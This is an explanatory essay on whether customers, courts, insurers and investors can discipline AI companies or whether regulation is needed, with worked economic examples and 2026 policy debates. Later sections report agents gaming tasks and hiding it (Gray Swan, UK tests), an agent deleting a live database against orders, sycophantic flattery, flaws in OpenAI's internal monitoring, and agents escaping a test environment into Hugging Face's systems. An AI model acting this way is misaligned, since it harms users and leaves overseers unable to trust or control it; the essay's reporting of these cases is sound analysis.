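# Which AI Risks Markets Can Handle and Which Require Public Intervention

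## The question, the minimal-state view and the terms

When an AI system harms people, or looks likely to, several parties can push the company behind it to be more careful. Customers can take their business elsewhere, victims can sue, insurers can raise their prices and investors can sell their shares. Governments can also write rules, inspect, license or ban. Economists and political philosophers have long asked how much of this to leave to private parties, and people now ask the same question about AI. Some hold that government should look after national security and leave every other AI risk to customers, courts, insurers and investors. Others think some AI risks will go unaddressed unless the state deals with them.

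The dispute sharpened in the United States in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the companies that train the most capable AI models to slow down together. Competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves, so Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let them talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the plan. Three days later a congressman asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what the administration was doing about AI safety. *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports his answer that the best guarantee of safety is to make the creators "liable for what they build and generate", and that Congress should not give them a "blank check on liability". *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (Pringle,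 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next week that the government would not absolve the companies of responsibility and that they could slow down whenever they liked.

Bessent conflated two requests. An antitrust waiver lets competitors talk to each other, while a liability exemption frees a company from paying for damage. Amodei asked for the waiver in his essay. Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, noted that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill for a liability exemption. OpenAI's policy chief said that the company did not currently think a waiver was necessary. It is consistent to grant either one and refuse the other.

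Critics of Bessent's position mostly agreed that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, but they denied that this makes rules unnecessary. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, pointed out that commercial aviation has both liability and regulation, and he thinks it needs both. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus 2026), the former White House technology official Karen Kornbluh gives cars, drugs and financial services as further examples, since all three have government standards, compliance checks and incident investigations as well as lawsuits.

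Marcus had been through the same argument in a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley, who thought that agencies usually end up serving the industries they oversee, asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat alone is powerful. Both had a point. A company that expects to lose a case in 2036 has a reason to be careful in 2026, so slow courts can still work. But the company has to believe that victims will identify it, that they will win, and that it will still have money for them to collect. (Hawley, by Marcus's account, now supports both liability and regulation.)

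### The minimal state and its versions

One argument for leaving AI risks to private parties is that a developer knows its own models and costs better than any official will. If the developer expects to pay for the damage its models cause, it has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent that damage, and no official needs to know the method in advance.

Another part of the argument concerns timing, since courts and customers respond mainly to harms that have happened, while a regulator who acts early has to guess. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want the government to build up its capacity to regulate AI, but they concede much of this argument. Their example of a bad guess is a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They add that rules tend to stick once adopted. They also think that excessive regulation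 of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. On this reasoning, a government has to weigh an unregulated risk against the risks that regulation creates.

The moral part of the case comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known modern defence of the minimal state, also called the night-watchman state. Such a state protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, defends the country and does nothing else. Nozick argues mainly from rights rather than efficiency. He holds that people own themselves and whatever they have justly acquired, so a state that taxes or commands them for any further purpose, however good, uses some people for the benefit of others. On his view, a regulation is not justified just because it would do more good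 than harm.

Nozick's minimal state is less permissive about AI than it sounds. It has police and courts, and a company whose product wrecks a stranger's property owes that stranger compensation. Nozick also didn't think that paying afterwards was always enough. In a chapter on risk, he allowed people to forbid activities that are too dangerous to others, as long as they compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as an epileptic forbidden to drive. He gave no exact threshold for "too dangerous". Someone who believed that a particular AI project carried a serious chance of killing strangers could therefore ask for a ban within Nozick's framework, and the disagreement would be about how large that chance is.

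"National security only" is a narrower position. Taken literally, it describes a state with an army and intelligence services but no civil courts. Nobody could then enforce a contract, an insurance policy or a claim for damages, and of the four private mechanisms only the customer's freedom to walk away would remain intact. So the position makes sense only if its holders take courts for granted and mean that the state should make no special rules for AI except for national security. They reason that an attack on the country threatens everyone at once and that individuals can't buy their own protection from it, so even people who distrust the state leave defence to it.

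The position appears in policy more as an instinct than as a worked-out theory. Pringle reported that President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In October 2026 the White House task force on AI nonetheless told companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, and it justified this as a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force named no penalties.

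Winter and Bullock base their objection on this exception. They think libertarian objections to regulating nuclear power stations have held up well, but that almost nobody would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. If AI systems come to have military uses on a similar scale, someone who supports intervention only for national security will have to accept a good deal of oversight. Winter and Bullock also reject leaving AI to the market until security problems appear, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. Their objection depends on AI becoming that powerful, so someone who expects it to remain an ordinary technology can dismiss it. They suggest that much of the enthusiasm for a hands-off policy rests on that expectation.

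Under a third version, ordinary law applies to AI in full and the government adds nothing to it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, put this most bluntly when he answered a White House request for advice on AI policy with "Do nothing." He explained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the government should neither subsidise nor regulate AI specially. He argued that it should deter harms through the laws and liability that apply to technology and commerce in general, since AI had not shown special risks that call for more. The policy writer Adam Thierer takes a similar position under the name "permissionless innovation", but adds voluntary industry standards.

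In the same post, Hanson said he thinks some AI-specific policies would be better than doing nothing, including insurance for workers against robots taking their jobs and a liability rule for "foom", a runaway burst of self-improvement by an AI system. He left them out because he expected officials to reduce any submission to whether there is a problem, and saying yes would set off a fight among elites with little experience to guide them. He thinks government does well with things like water, sewers and electricity, where ordinary people have long experience and can see what they are getting, but badly with nuclear energy, zoning or medicine, where they cannot.

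So Hanson's submission is a forecast about politics, and it does not show that markets can handle every AI risk. Hanson wrote that there was little experience of AI problems. The public has had more since then, including the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. This weakens one of his two conditions for bad regulation. The other still holds for rare disasters, because nobody can see the catastrophe that a rule prevented.

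The fourth version is the liability-first position of Bessent and David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes Sacks telling the companies to slow down if they wished, and to stop "pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks believes that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. Bessent also worried about regulatory capture, in which the large companies would write the rules to suit themselves.

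Hanson doubts that government can improve matters, while Bessent and Sacks claim that the prospect of paying damages will produce safety. The columnist Andy Kessler offers a supporting case in *The Real AI Fear* (2026). BMW and Mercedes had approval in Germany for cars that let the driver look away from the road, but in 2026 both retreated to systems that keep the driver in charge. The companies cited costs. Kessler is convinced that the real reason was liability, because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in the first kind of car and the driver for a crash in the second. If his guess about their motives is right, it supports his view that liability changes what companies do, but it also shows that a company can respond by shifting the blame to its users rather than making the product safer.

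Sacks's position is also less strict than his slogans. He told Bloomberg that the United States should set some transparency and audit standards for AI, provided the auditors are truly independent of the companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Such standards would be a public rule about information, which goes beyond both Hanson's advice and "national security only".

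Relying on ordinary law may not be enough to make AI companies liable. Software companies mostly sell their products as they are and disclaim responsibility in long contracts that users accept. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that courts threw out such disclaimers for physical goods decades ago but have let them stand for software. Lawyers have also struggled to define reasonable care for a software developer. If AI is treated the same way, Hanson's policy of relying on the usual law could leave AI companies paying for little, and Bessent's promise that creators will answer for what they build might require new law. The investor Mark Cuban asked Sacks who would pass the new laws or work out how the old ones apply.

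The argument also doesn't divide neatly between left and right. In *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, called the libertarian "do nothing" strategy dangerous. He argued that markets themselves depend on rules, such as antitrust and consumer protection law.

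### A worked example and the basic terms

Suppose an AI company is about to release a product that has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $40 million safeguard would cut that chance to 1%. Paying for the safeguard is an example of what economists call *care*, the money or time a company spends to make harm less likely or less severe.

The expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $200 million without the safeguard (2% of $10 billion) and $100 million with it. The safeguard prevents $100 million in expected harm and costs $40 million, so people as a whole are $60 million better off if the company buys it.

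Whether the company buys the safeguard depends on the share of the harm it expects to bear, *s*. The company comes out ahead when *s* × $100 million is more than $40 million, so *s* must be above 40%. If it would bear all of the harm, it buys the safeguard without anybody telling it to. If it would bear none, the safeguard only adds $40 million in costs, and a company that cares only about profit skips it.

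The harm that the company does not bear is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction and so does not enter its price. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives the example of OpenAI selling a product that risks harming a third person. Neither OpenAI nor the buyer has to count that risk when they agree on a price. Making whoever caused the harm pay for it gives them a reason to count the risk. In the earlier example, this pushes *s* towards 100%.

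Weil draws a comparison with someone deciding whether to drive or walk to work, who weighs the money, time and health effects. We mostly trust people with that decision because they bear the consequences. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, sees the technology industry's last 25 years as a history of externalities that nobody properly accounted for.

When the company skips the safeguard, the result is a *market failure*, a situation in which people acting in their own interest leave everyone worse off than they could be. Here, people together miss out on $60 million. A market failure can occur in an orderly market where everyone behaves lawfully and sensibly.

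Besides externalities, another source of market failure is *public goods*. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they pay, so markets undersupply it. Suppose the $40 million safeguard is a published technique that any developer can copy, and that five companies would each save $20 million by using it. Together they would save $100 million, but no single company would save enough to justify paying for the work, and each would rather wait for another to do it. Even an administration that wants to rely mainly on liability supplies some public goods. The Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency run a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which Bracken describes as coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes.

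A market failure alone does not justify intervention, because governments fail too. A *government failure* is a public intervention that does worse than the market outcome it was meant to correct. If a regulator forces the company to buy the safeguard, and the paperwork and delay cost another $70 million, the safeguard still yields its net $60 million, but the intervention leaves people $10 million worse off overall. Hanson's submission amounts to a prediction that AI regulation would mostly turn out this way. Anyone answering him has to show that a particular rule would cost less than the failure it fixes.

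The example treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to its average, though insurers and victims do not. It also puts a dollar figure on harms that may include deaths. Finally, it assumes that somebody knows the 2% and the 1%, but for most AI risks nobody knows such figures. Without them, a regulator cannot set a good rule and a company cannot judge which precautions are worth paying for.

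### Five tests

The outcome in the example depends on *s*, the share of the harm the company expects to bear, and on the company's cost of taking care. Five questions about a given AI risk help estimate both.

1. Does the harm fall on the customer? Customers who expect to suffer from a product will pay less for it or leave, so some of the harm comes back to the company as lost sales. Strangers to the transaction have no sales to withhold. Harm to the buyer or user is *customer harm*, and harm to people who neither bought nor used the product is *third-party harm*.

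2. Can buyers see the risk? Customers who cannot tell a 2% product from a 1% product will not pay extra for the safer one. The company may then skip the safeguard even though its own customers would be the victims.

3. Can the harm be traced to a company? A court needs a defendant. With AI there may be several candidates, because one company trains a model and another puts it to use. 新浪网's *特朗普拟以法律责任约束AI行业，失控模型谁担责成焦点* (2026), relaying Bloomberg Businessweek, identifies this choice between developer and deployer as a dispute that the administration's reliance on liability is storing up.

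4. Can the company pay? A company cannot lose more than it has. Any damage beyond that point falls on the victims, and the prospect of it gives the company no further reason to be careful.

5. Does a rival gain if the company is careful? The safeguard may cost more than its $40 million if buying it means releasing the product later and losing customers to a competitor who did not wait. This question is about the price of care, so a company that would bear most of the harm may still fail to buy the safeguard.

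A risk does not have to pass all five. Harm to strangers fails the first, but if victims can trace it to a company with enough money, the courts can make up for the lack of pressure from customers. Harm to customers who understand it may not require a court. The third and fourth questions matter almost as much to insurers as to victims, because a company that nobody can successfully sue has little reason to buy liability cover.

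## How customers discipline AI companies

Customers can make a company more careful without suing it or persuading an official to act, provided the harm falls on them and they can foresee it. In the running example, suppose the AI product has 100 million customers, each willing to pay up to $20 a year for a perfectly safe version. Suppose also that the $10 billion of harm would fall entirely on these customers, at $100 each.

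A 2% chance of losing $100 costs a customer $2 on average, so a customer who knows the odds will pay no more than $18 for a product that would otherwise be worth $20. The $40 million safeguard cuts the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $1, which raises the price the customer will pay to $19. At 100 million sales a year, annual revenue rises from $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion. The extra $100 million exceeds the cost of the safeguard, so the company buys it out of self-interest.

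In this case, legal liability would give the company no additional reason to add the safeguard. If the company had to compensate every victim in full, customers would stop worrying about the harm and pay the whole $20. The company would then take in $2 billion, expect to pay $100 million in damages and spend $40 million on the safeguard, leaving $1.86 billion. Without liability, it would take in $1.9 billion and spend $40 million on the safeguard, leaving the same $1.86 billion. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016), a review of economic models, shows that this holds generally under the traditional assumptions. The seller chooses the level of safety that minimizes production cost plus expected harm, regardless of liability or competition.

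The result depends heavily on what customers can see, as the second of the five tests suggests. If they cannot observe safety at all, sensible customers will assume that a company that pays no damages has spent nothing on it. If they see part of the improvement, they will pay for that part. If they value the safeguard at 30 cents when it is worth $1 to them, the company recovers only $30 million of the $40 million cost, so it skips the safeguard. In this case *s* is 30%, below the 40% that the company needs.

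### Reputation and repeat customers

Many buyers learn how good a product is only after they have paid for it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep its promises to such buyers if no court enforces them. The buyers can respond only by no longer buying from the seller. A seller that promises high quality and delivers low quality saves money once and then loses its customers, so it keeps its promises only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time saving.

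The threat of losing customers deters cheating only if the price is higher than the cost of production. A seller that just covers its costs has no future profit to lose, and in Klein and Leffler's model it always cheats. Buyers who want quality therefore have to pay a premium, which works like a deposit that the seller forfeits by cheating. Spending on a brand name can serve a similar purpose, because the company cannot recover that money if its customers leave.

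Klein and Leffler assume that a cheated buyer tells all the others at no cost, so everybody knows by the next round of purchases. On that assumption, the prospect of losing a fairly small annual profit is enough to keep the AI company honest. Skipping the safeguard saves it $40 million, which at 5% interest is worth the same as a profit of $2 million a year forever.

But customers react only when a disaster happens, because they can't see whether a company has skipped a safeguard. Skipping it makes a disaster only one percentage point more likely, so the company will spend $40 million on the safeguard only if losing its customers would cost it at least $4 billion. Google may well have that much to lose, but a start-up with a few thousand users does not. Reputation should therefore work much better against everyday faults than against rare disasters, and better on large companies than on small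 ones.

### Can markets replace product liability?

The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made the best-known argument that customers can do much of what courts do to make products safe. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) argues that for widely sold products, market forces and regulation already produce most of the safety that lawsuits are supposed to produce. Legal costs also average more than a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

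In some of their examples, customers punished a company severely. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Sales of Odwalla's juices fell by 90% in 1996 after an E. coli outbreak killed one person and made about sixty ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. The Audi case shows that customers can be wrong, since a later US government study blamed the drivers.

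Polinsky and Shavell then looked for evidence that liability had improved safety beyond this. Makers of small aircraft saw their liability costs rise about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than it had before. Lawsuits against makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year to 217, but the vaccine did not change. Studies of car safety found that manufacturers made cars safer mainly because they feared for their reputations and faced pressure from regulators, although lawsuits may have hastened some of the improvements. The evidence is limited, and the economists Daniel Kessler and Daniel Rubinfeld called such work only suggestive, because regulation and much else changed during the same years.

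The argument gives limited support to a hands-off policy on AI. Aircraft, cars and vaccines all had a dedicated safety regulator, and Polinsky and Shavell credit both market forces and regulation for product safety. They expect customers to respond weakly when losses are small, rare, delayed by years or hard to trace to the product. They also think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures people who aren't its customers.

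Later economic models add the effect of competition. The traditional model treats safety as a cost that rises with each unit sold, but a company often pays for safety research once, before launch, no matter how many customers it later has. If five equal companies share the 100 million customers, each can earn only $20 million from a $40 million safeguard, so none builds it. The five companies in the earlier example also wouldn't pay for a shared technique, but in this case each company has to build its own safeguard. Five safeguards would cost $200 million and prevent only $100 million of harm, so society is also better off without them.

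A company might instead use the safeguard to attract its rivals' customers. If each new customer brings $10 of profit, four million of them cover the cost. The other companies must then buy it too or lose business, and the five end up spending more on safety than it is worth. Daughety and Reinganum find that extra competitors reduce each company's investment in safety, but that when products are close substitutes, competition for customers can push investment above the ideal level.

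The second effect disappears if customers cannot see which company is safer. If they judge only the industry's average, a careful company shares the credit with its careless rivals and has less reason to be careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that reputation tends to discipline companies less well as competition increases. Chatbots are close substitutes, so AI companies will probably compete hard to fix the faults that users notice and much less to fix the others.

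### What customers have done so far

Business customers have the most bargaining power, since they buy in bulk and lose money when a product fails. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that uncertainty about AI's risks is a major reason why large companies hesitate to adopt it, and that some suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover the customer's losses, to keep up sales. An indemnity suits buyers who cannot judge a product's safety, because they only have to read the contract, and it gives the supplier a reason to be careful, as the threat of a lawsuit would. However, the best-known AI indemnities, such as the one Microsoft announced in 2023, cover copyright claims and would not pay for damage done by a faulty agent.

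Coding agents, which write and run software on their own, are a clearer example of buyers demanding reliability. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive called this unacceptable and within days announced automatic separation of test and live databases. The harm was immediate, visible and easy to trace, and it fell on a paying customer with a large audience.

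OpenAI reacted about as quickly to complaints from ordinary users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Users posted examples and mocked them, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's explanation of the episode makes customers look less reliable as a safeguard. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. Customers' ridicule later ended the problem, but their approval had helped cause it. OpenAI published no figure for lost users or revenue, so it is hard to say whether it feared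 losing money or simply disliked the embarrassment.

There is at least one measurement of users leaving after a scandal. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the US military, just after its rival Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, recorded a 295% jump in US removals of the ChatGPT app in one day, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51%. These figures show that many people can switch chatbots easily, but they don't measure how many stayed away or cancelled a paid subscription. The users were also objecting to a military contract rather than to a danger to themselves.

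Share prices also provide evidence. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares would have moved without a piece of news and treat the difference from the actual movement as the effect of that news. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21.04% at five American firms, and a loss of 0.13% across their industry over three days.

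The second result is hard to rely on, because one firm's collapse can account for most of an average across five firms. Firms with AI incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy, so some may already have been in trouble. Competition can also distort the estimates. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out that bad news for one chipmaker can raise the shares of another. If the index researchers use as a benchmark includes that rival, the first company's loss will look larger than it was.

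Even a reliable estimate would not isolate the effect of customers, since investors also sell when they expect fines, lawsuits or repair bills. The studies also mostly concern companies that use AI. The method could not be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares in the years studied.

Companies can also respond to an incident by denying it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified the publicly reported responses in 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents. It added categories to an existing classification, including corrective action and denial, because the old one left out common responses. A company that corrects a fault may be responding to a court or a regulator rather than to its customers, so corrections are weak evidence of customer pressure. The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody seems to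 have measured how much more customers will pay for a safer AI model, on which the whole mechanism depends.

### Where customer pressure fails

Some users like features that harm them. Suppose that flattery gives a user $1 of pleasure a year and causes $2 of harm that the user does not notice. A company that removes the flattery can charge $1 less, so it earns more by leaving the flattery in. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users who had grown attached to the older model's warmth protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. It is not clear that the older model harmed most of them, and adults may reasonably prefer a warm chatbot. But the episode shows that customers push for what they enjoy, whether or not it is good for them.

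Customers put less pressure on companies to make a product safer when it is free, even if they understand the risk. Most ChatGPT users, for instance, don't pay for it. In the example, a customer values the product at $20 and expects to lose $2 from the unsafe version or $1 from the safer one. If the product is free, the customer will keep using the unsafe version because it leaves them $18 better off than not using the product. The company doesn't have to lower a price to keep them, so it loses nothing by skipping the safeguard unless a rival offers something better.

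Switching costs protect a careless company in a similar way. Moving to a rival may mean losing years of stored conversations or rebuilding a firm's software. If the user puts that cost at $5, a safety improvement worth $1 a year may not be enough to make them move. A business can negotiate before it commits, but an established user has mostly lost that chance.

The person harmed by an AI product is sometimes not its buyer. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, argues that companies that deploy unfair AI face lawsuits, consumer backlash and competitive pressure to improve. In hiring, though, the customer is the employer. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects has no subscription to cancel and may never learn that software made the decision. The employer loses a good candidate but may not realise it.

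Children who use chatbots are in a similar position. Whether or not a parent pays for the subscription, the parent sees little of what the chatbot writes. The child sees it but may like it, and is poorly placed to judge the danger. Customer pressure then depends on parents finding out in time, and some who found out too late have sued.

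## What buyers cannot see, and who can check

Customers can reward a safer AI product only if they can tell which product is safer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen when they can't, using the example of used cars, some of which are "lemons" with hidden faults. Suppose half the used cars on offer are good. A good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $11,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than $8,000, the average value of a car to them. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons stay on the market, and once buyers realise this they will pay at most $5,000. No good cars are sold, even though each sale would have produced a gain of $1,000.

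Economists call this gap between what sellers and buyers know an *information asymmetry*. Suppose two AI companies have 100 million customers each, and their agents are identical except that one has the $40 million safeguard. Customers who could see the difference would pay $19 a year for the safer agent and $18 for the other. Customers who can't see it pay both companies the average, $18.50. The safeguard earns the careful company nothing, so the company drops it. Customers who work this out expect every agent to be unsafe and pay $18. Akerlof's car owners can't choose the quality of the cars they already have, while an AI company chooses how safe to make its product, but in both markets only the worse goods remain on sale.

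Akerlof assumed that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but AI companies often don't. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that scientists cannot yet explain how large models work or predict which abilities will appear as the models grow. A company also has little reason to find out how risky its agent is, because a bad result could hurt its sales, and customers won't notice if it never checked.

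### Private remedies and what they need

Akerlof noted that markets develop remedies, such as guarantees and brand names. A brand works through reputation, which does little against rare disasters. A guarantee can do more, because an AI company that promises to compensate every customer in full bears the whole harm, which makes the safeguard worth buying. Offering the guarantee also costs a careful company less than a careless one, so customers can infer something about how careful a company is from whether it is willing to offer one.

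That only works if the company can pay what it promised. The $10 billion would fall due all at once, and a company with only $500 million could offer the same warranty, knowing that it would never pay more than $500 million. The safeguard would cost this company $40 million and reduce its expected payout by only $5 million, from $10 million to $5 million, so it skips the safeguard. The customer must also be able to prove that the agent caused the loss. And a fully covered customer may take less care with the agent because someone else bears the loss, a problem known as *moral hazard*.

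Voluntary disclosure can work without any promise to pay. The economist Sanford Grossman explained why in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). The company with the best safety results publishes them, because otherwise customers will treat it as average. The average of the silent companies then falls, so the next best company publishes too, and so on until only the worst have anything to gain from silence. This only works if the companies have the results, lying is hard, and customers notice who has published nothing.

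AI companies publish a lot of safety information, but customers struggle to compare it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, notes that most public safety data about AI models comes from the developers' own tests. A developer can therefore choose tests on which its model does well.

A third party can solve this by certifying products, provided it measures what buyers care about. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) examines ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires a business to write an AI policy, assess the impact of its systems and keep records, but the business decides how to measure and limit the risks. The 1% company and the 2% company could therefore both earn the certificate. Customers also can't easily look up what such a certificate means.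 Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI, under a licence that barred them from sharing the text.

They also object to certification because a private standards body has no public mandate to settle disputes about values, a problem that better information would not solve. Engineers can agree that a steam boiler should not explode, but whether hiring software treats applicants fairly is partly a question of values.

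### How well outside testing works

Independent testers avoid some of these problems by running the same test on everybody's models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

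These differences are large, but a user who chats with the models for an hour would probably miss them, because a confident wrong answer looks like a right one. The number is also easy to misread, because a model that guesses less often when it lacks the answer can still give more wrong answers overall. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses at 59% of the rest gives about six wrong answers, while one that answers 40 correctly and guesses at 11% of the rest gives about seven. A law firm and a casual user might reasonably prefer different models, but both would need to understand the measure to choose well.

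In December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers a danger that is harder for customers to spot. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by satisfying the scoring without doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

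| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a customer would learn little from the brand alone. A business choosing an agent can now see this difference and may pay for it.

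The scores are less informative about disasters. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about behaviour when more is at stake. Anthropic researchers found some support for this in August 2026, when models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But nobody knows how to tell from a cheating rate on office tasks whether the chance of $10 billion in harm is 2% or 1%.

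Test design matters as well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A customer would conclude from this result alone that the products are all alike, but from Gray Swan's alone that they differ enormously. Both results could be right, because the tests covered different tasks and possibly different models.

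Some dangers arise inside the company, where customers cannot test for them. Developers use their own agents heavily before and after release, and they run monitoring systems to catch agents that misbehave. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the results of a trial in which researchers with inside access found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and METR's statement that it had not checked this. The trial shows that outsiders can find problems a company missed and that a company will sometimes let them publish, but the public still has to take OpenAI's word for the fixes.

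### Who pays the tester and who opens the door

Published test results are a public good, so no single customer has much reason to pay for them. Funding therefore tends to come from AI companies or from donors, many of whom made their money in AI.

Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, gives unusually exact funding figures in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Employees of Anthropic provided 32% of its 2025 revenue and employees of OpenAI provided 6%, all as personal donations without conditions. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

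Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that such arrangements do not make evaluators independent. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between all three kinds of organization. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that audit oil companies. He anticipates the objection that particular donors have given up their stakes or particular employees have sold their shares, but he thinks the problem is the structure, because an evaluator cannot reassure a public that does not trust it.

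The evaluators have tried to meet the objection with rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep editorial control, that AI companies neither own nor govern them, and that no payment depend on the findings. In his second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the forum's longer standard overlooks recent employment and pending job offers. He also argued that no such rule can stop an evaluator from hoping that the company will invite it back.

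METR published unflattering findings about OpenAI, which counts against the strongest version of his charge. Other evaluators may still have softened their findings, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. The people best able to test a frontier model have often worked at a company that builds one, so a rule excluding them all would leave few competent testers.

Outside evaluators also have limited access. They have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too little, because a dangerous model may do damage inside the company long before release, and because much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo adds that testing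 the finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo is in the business of evaluating AI companies from within, so it gains if they accept the argument, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

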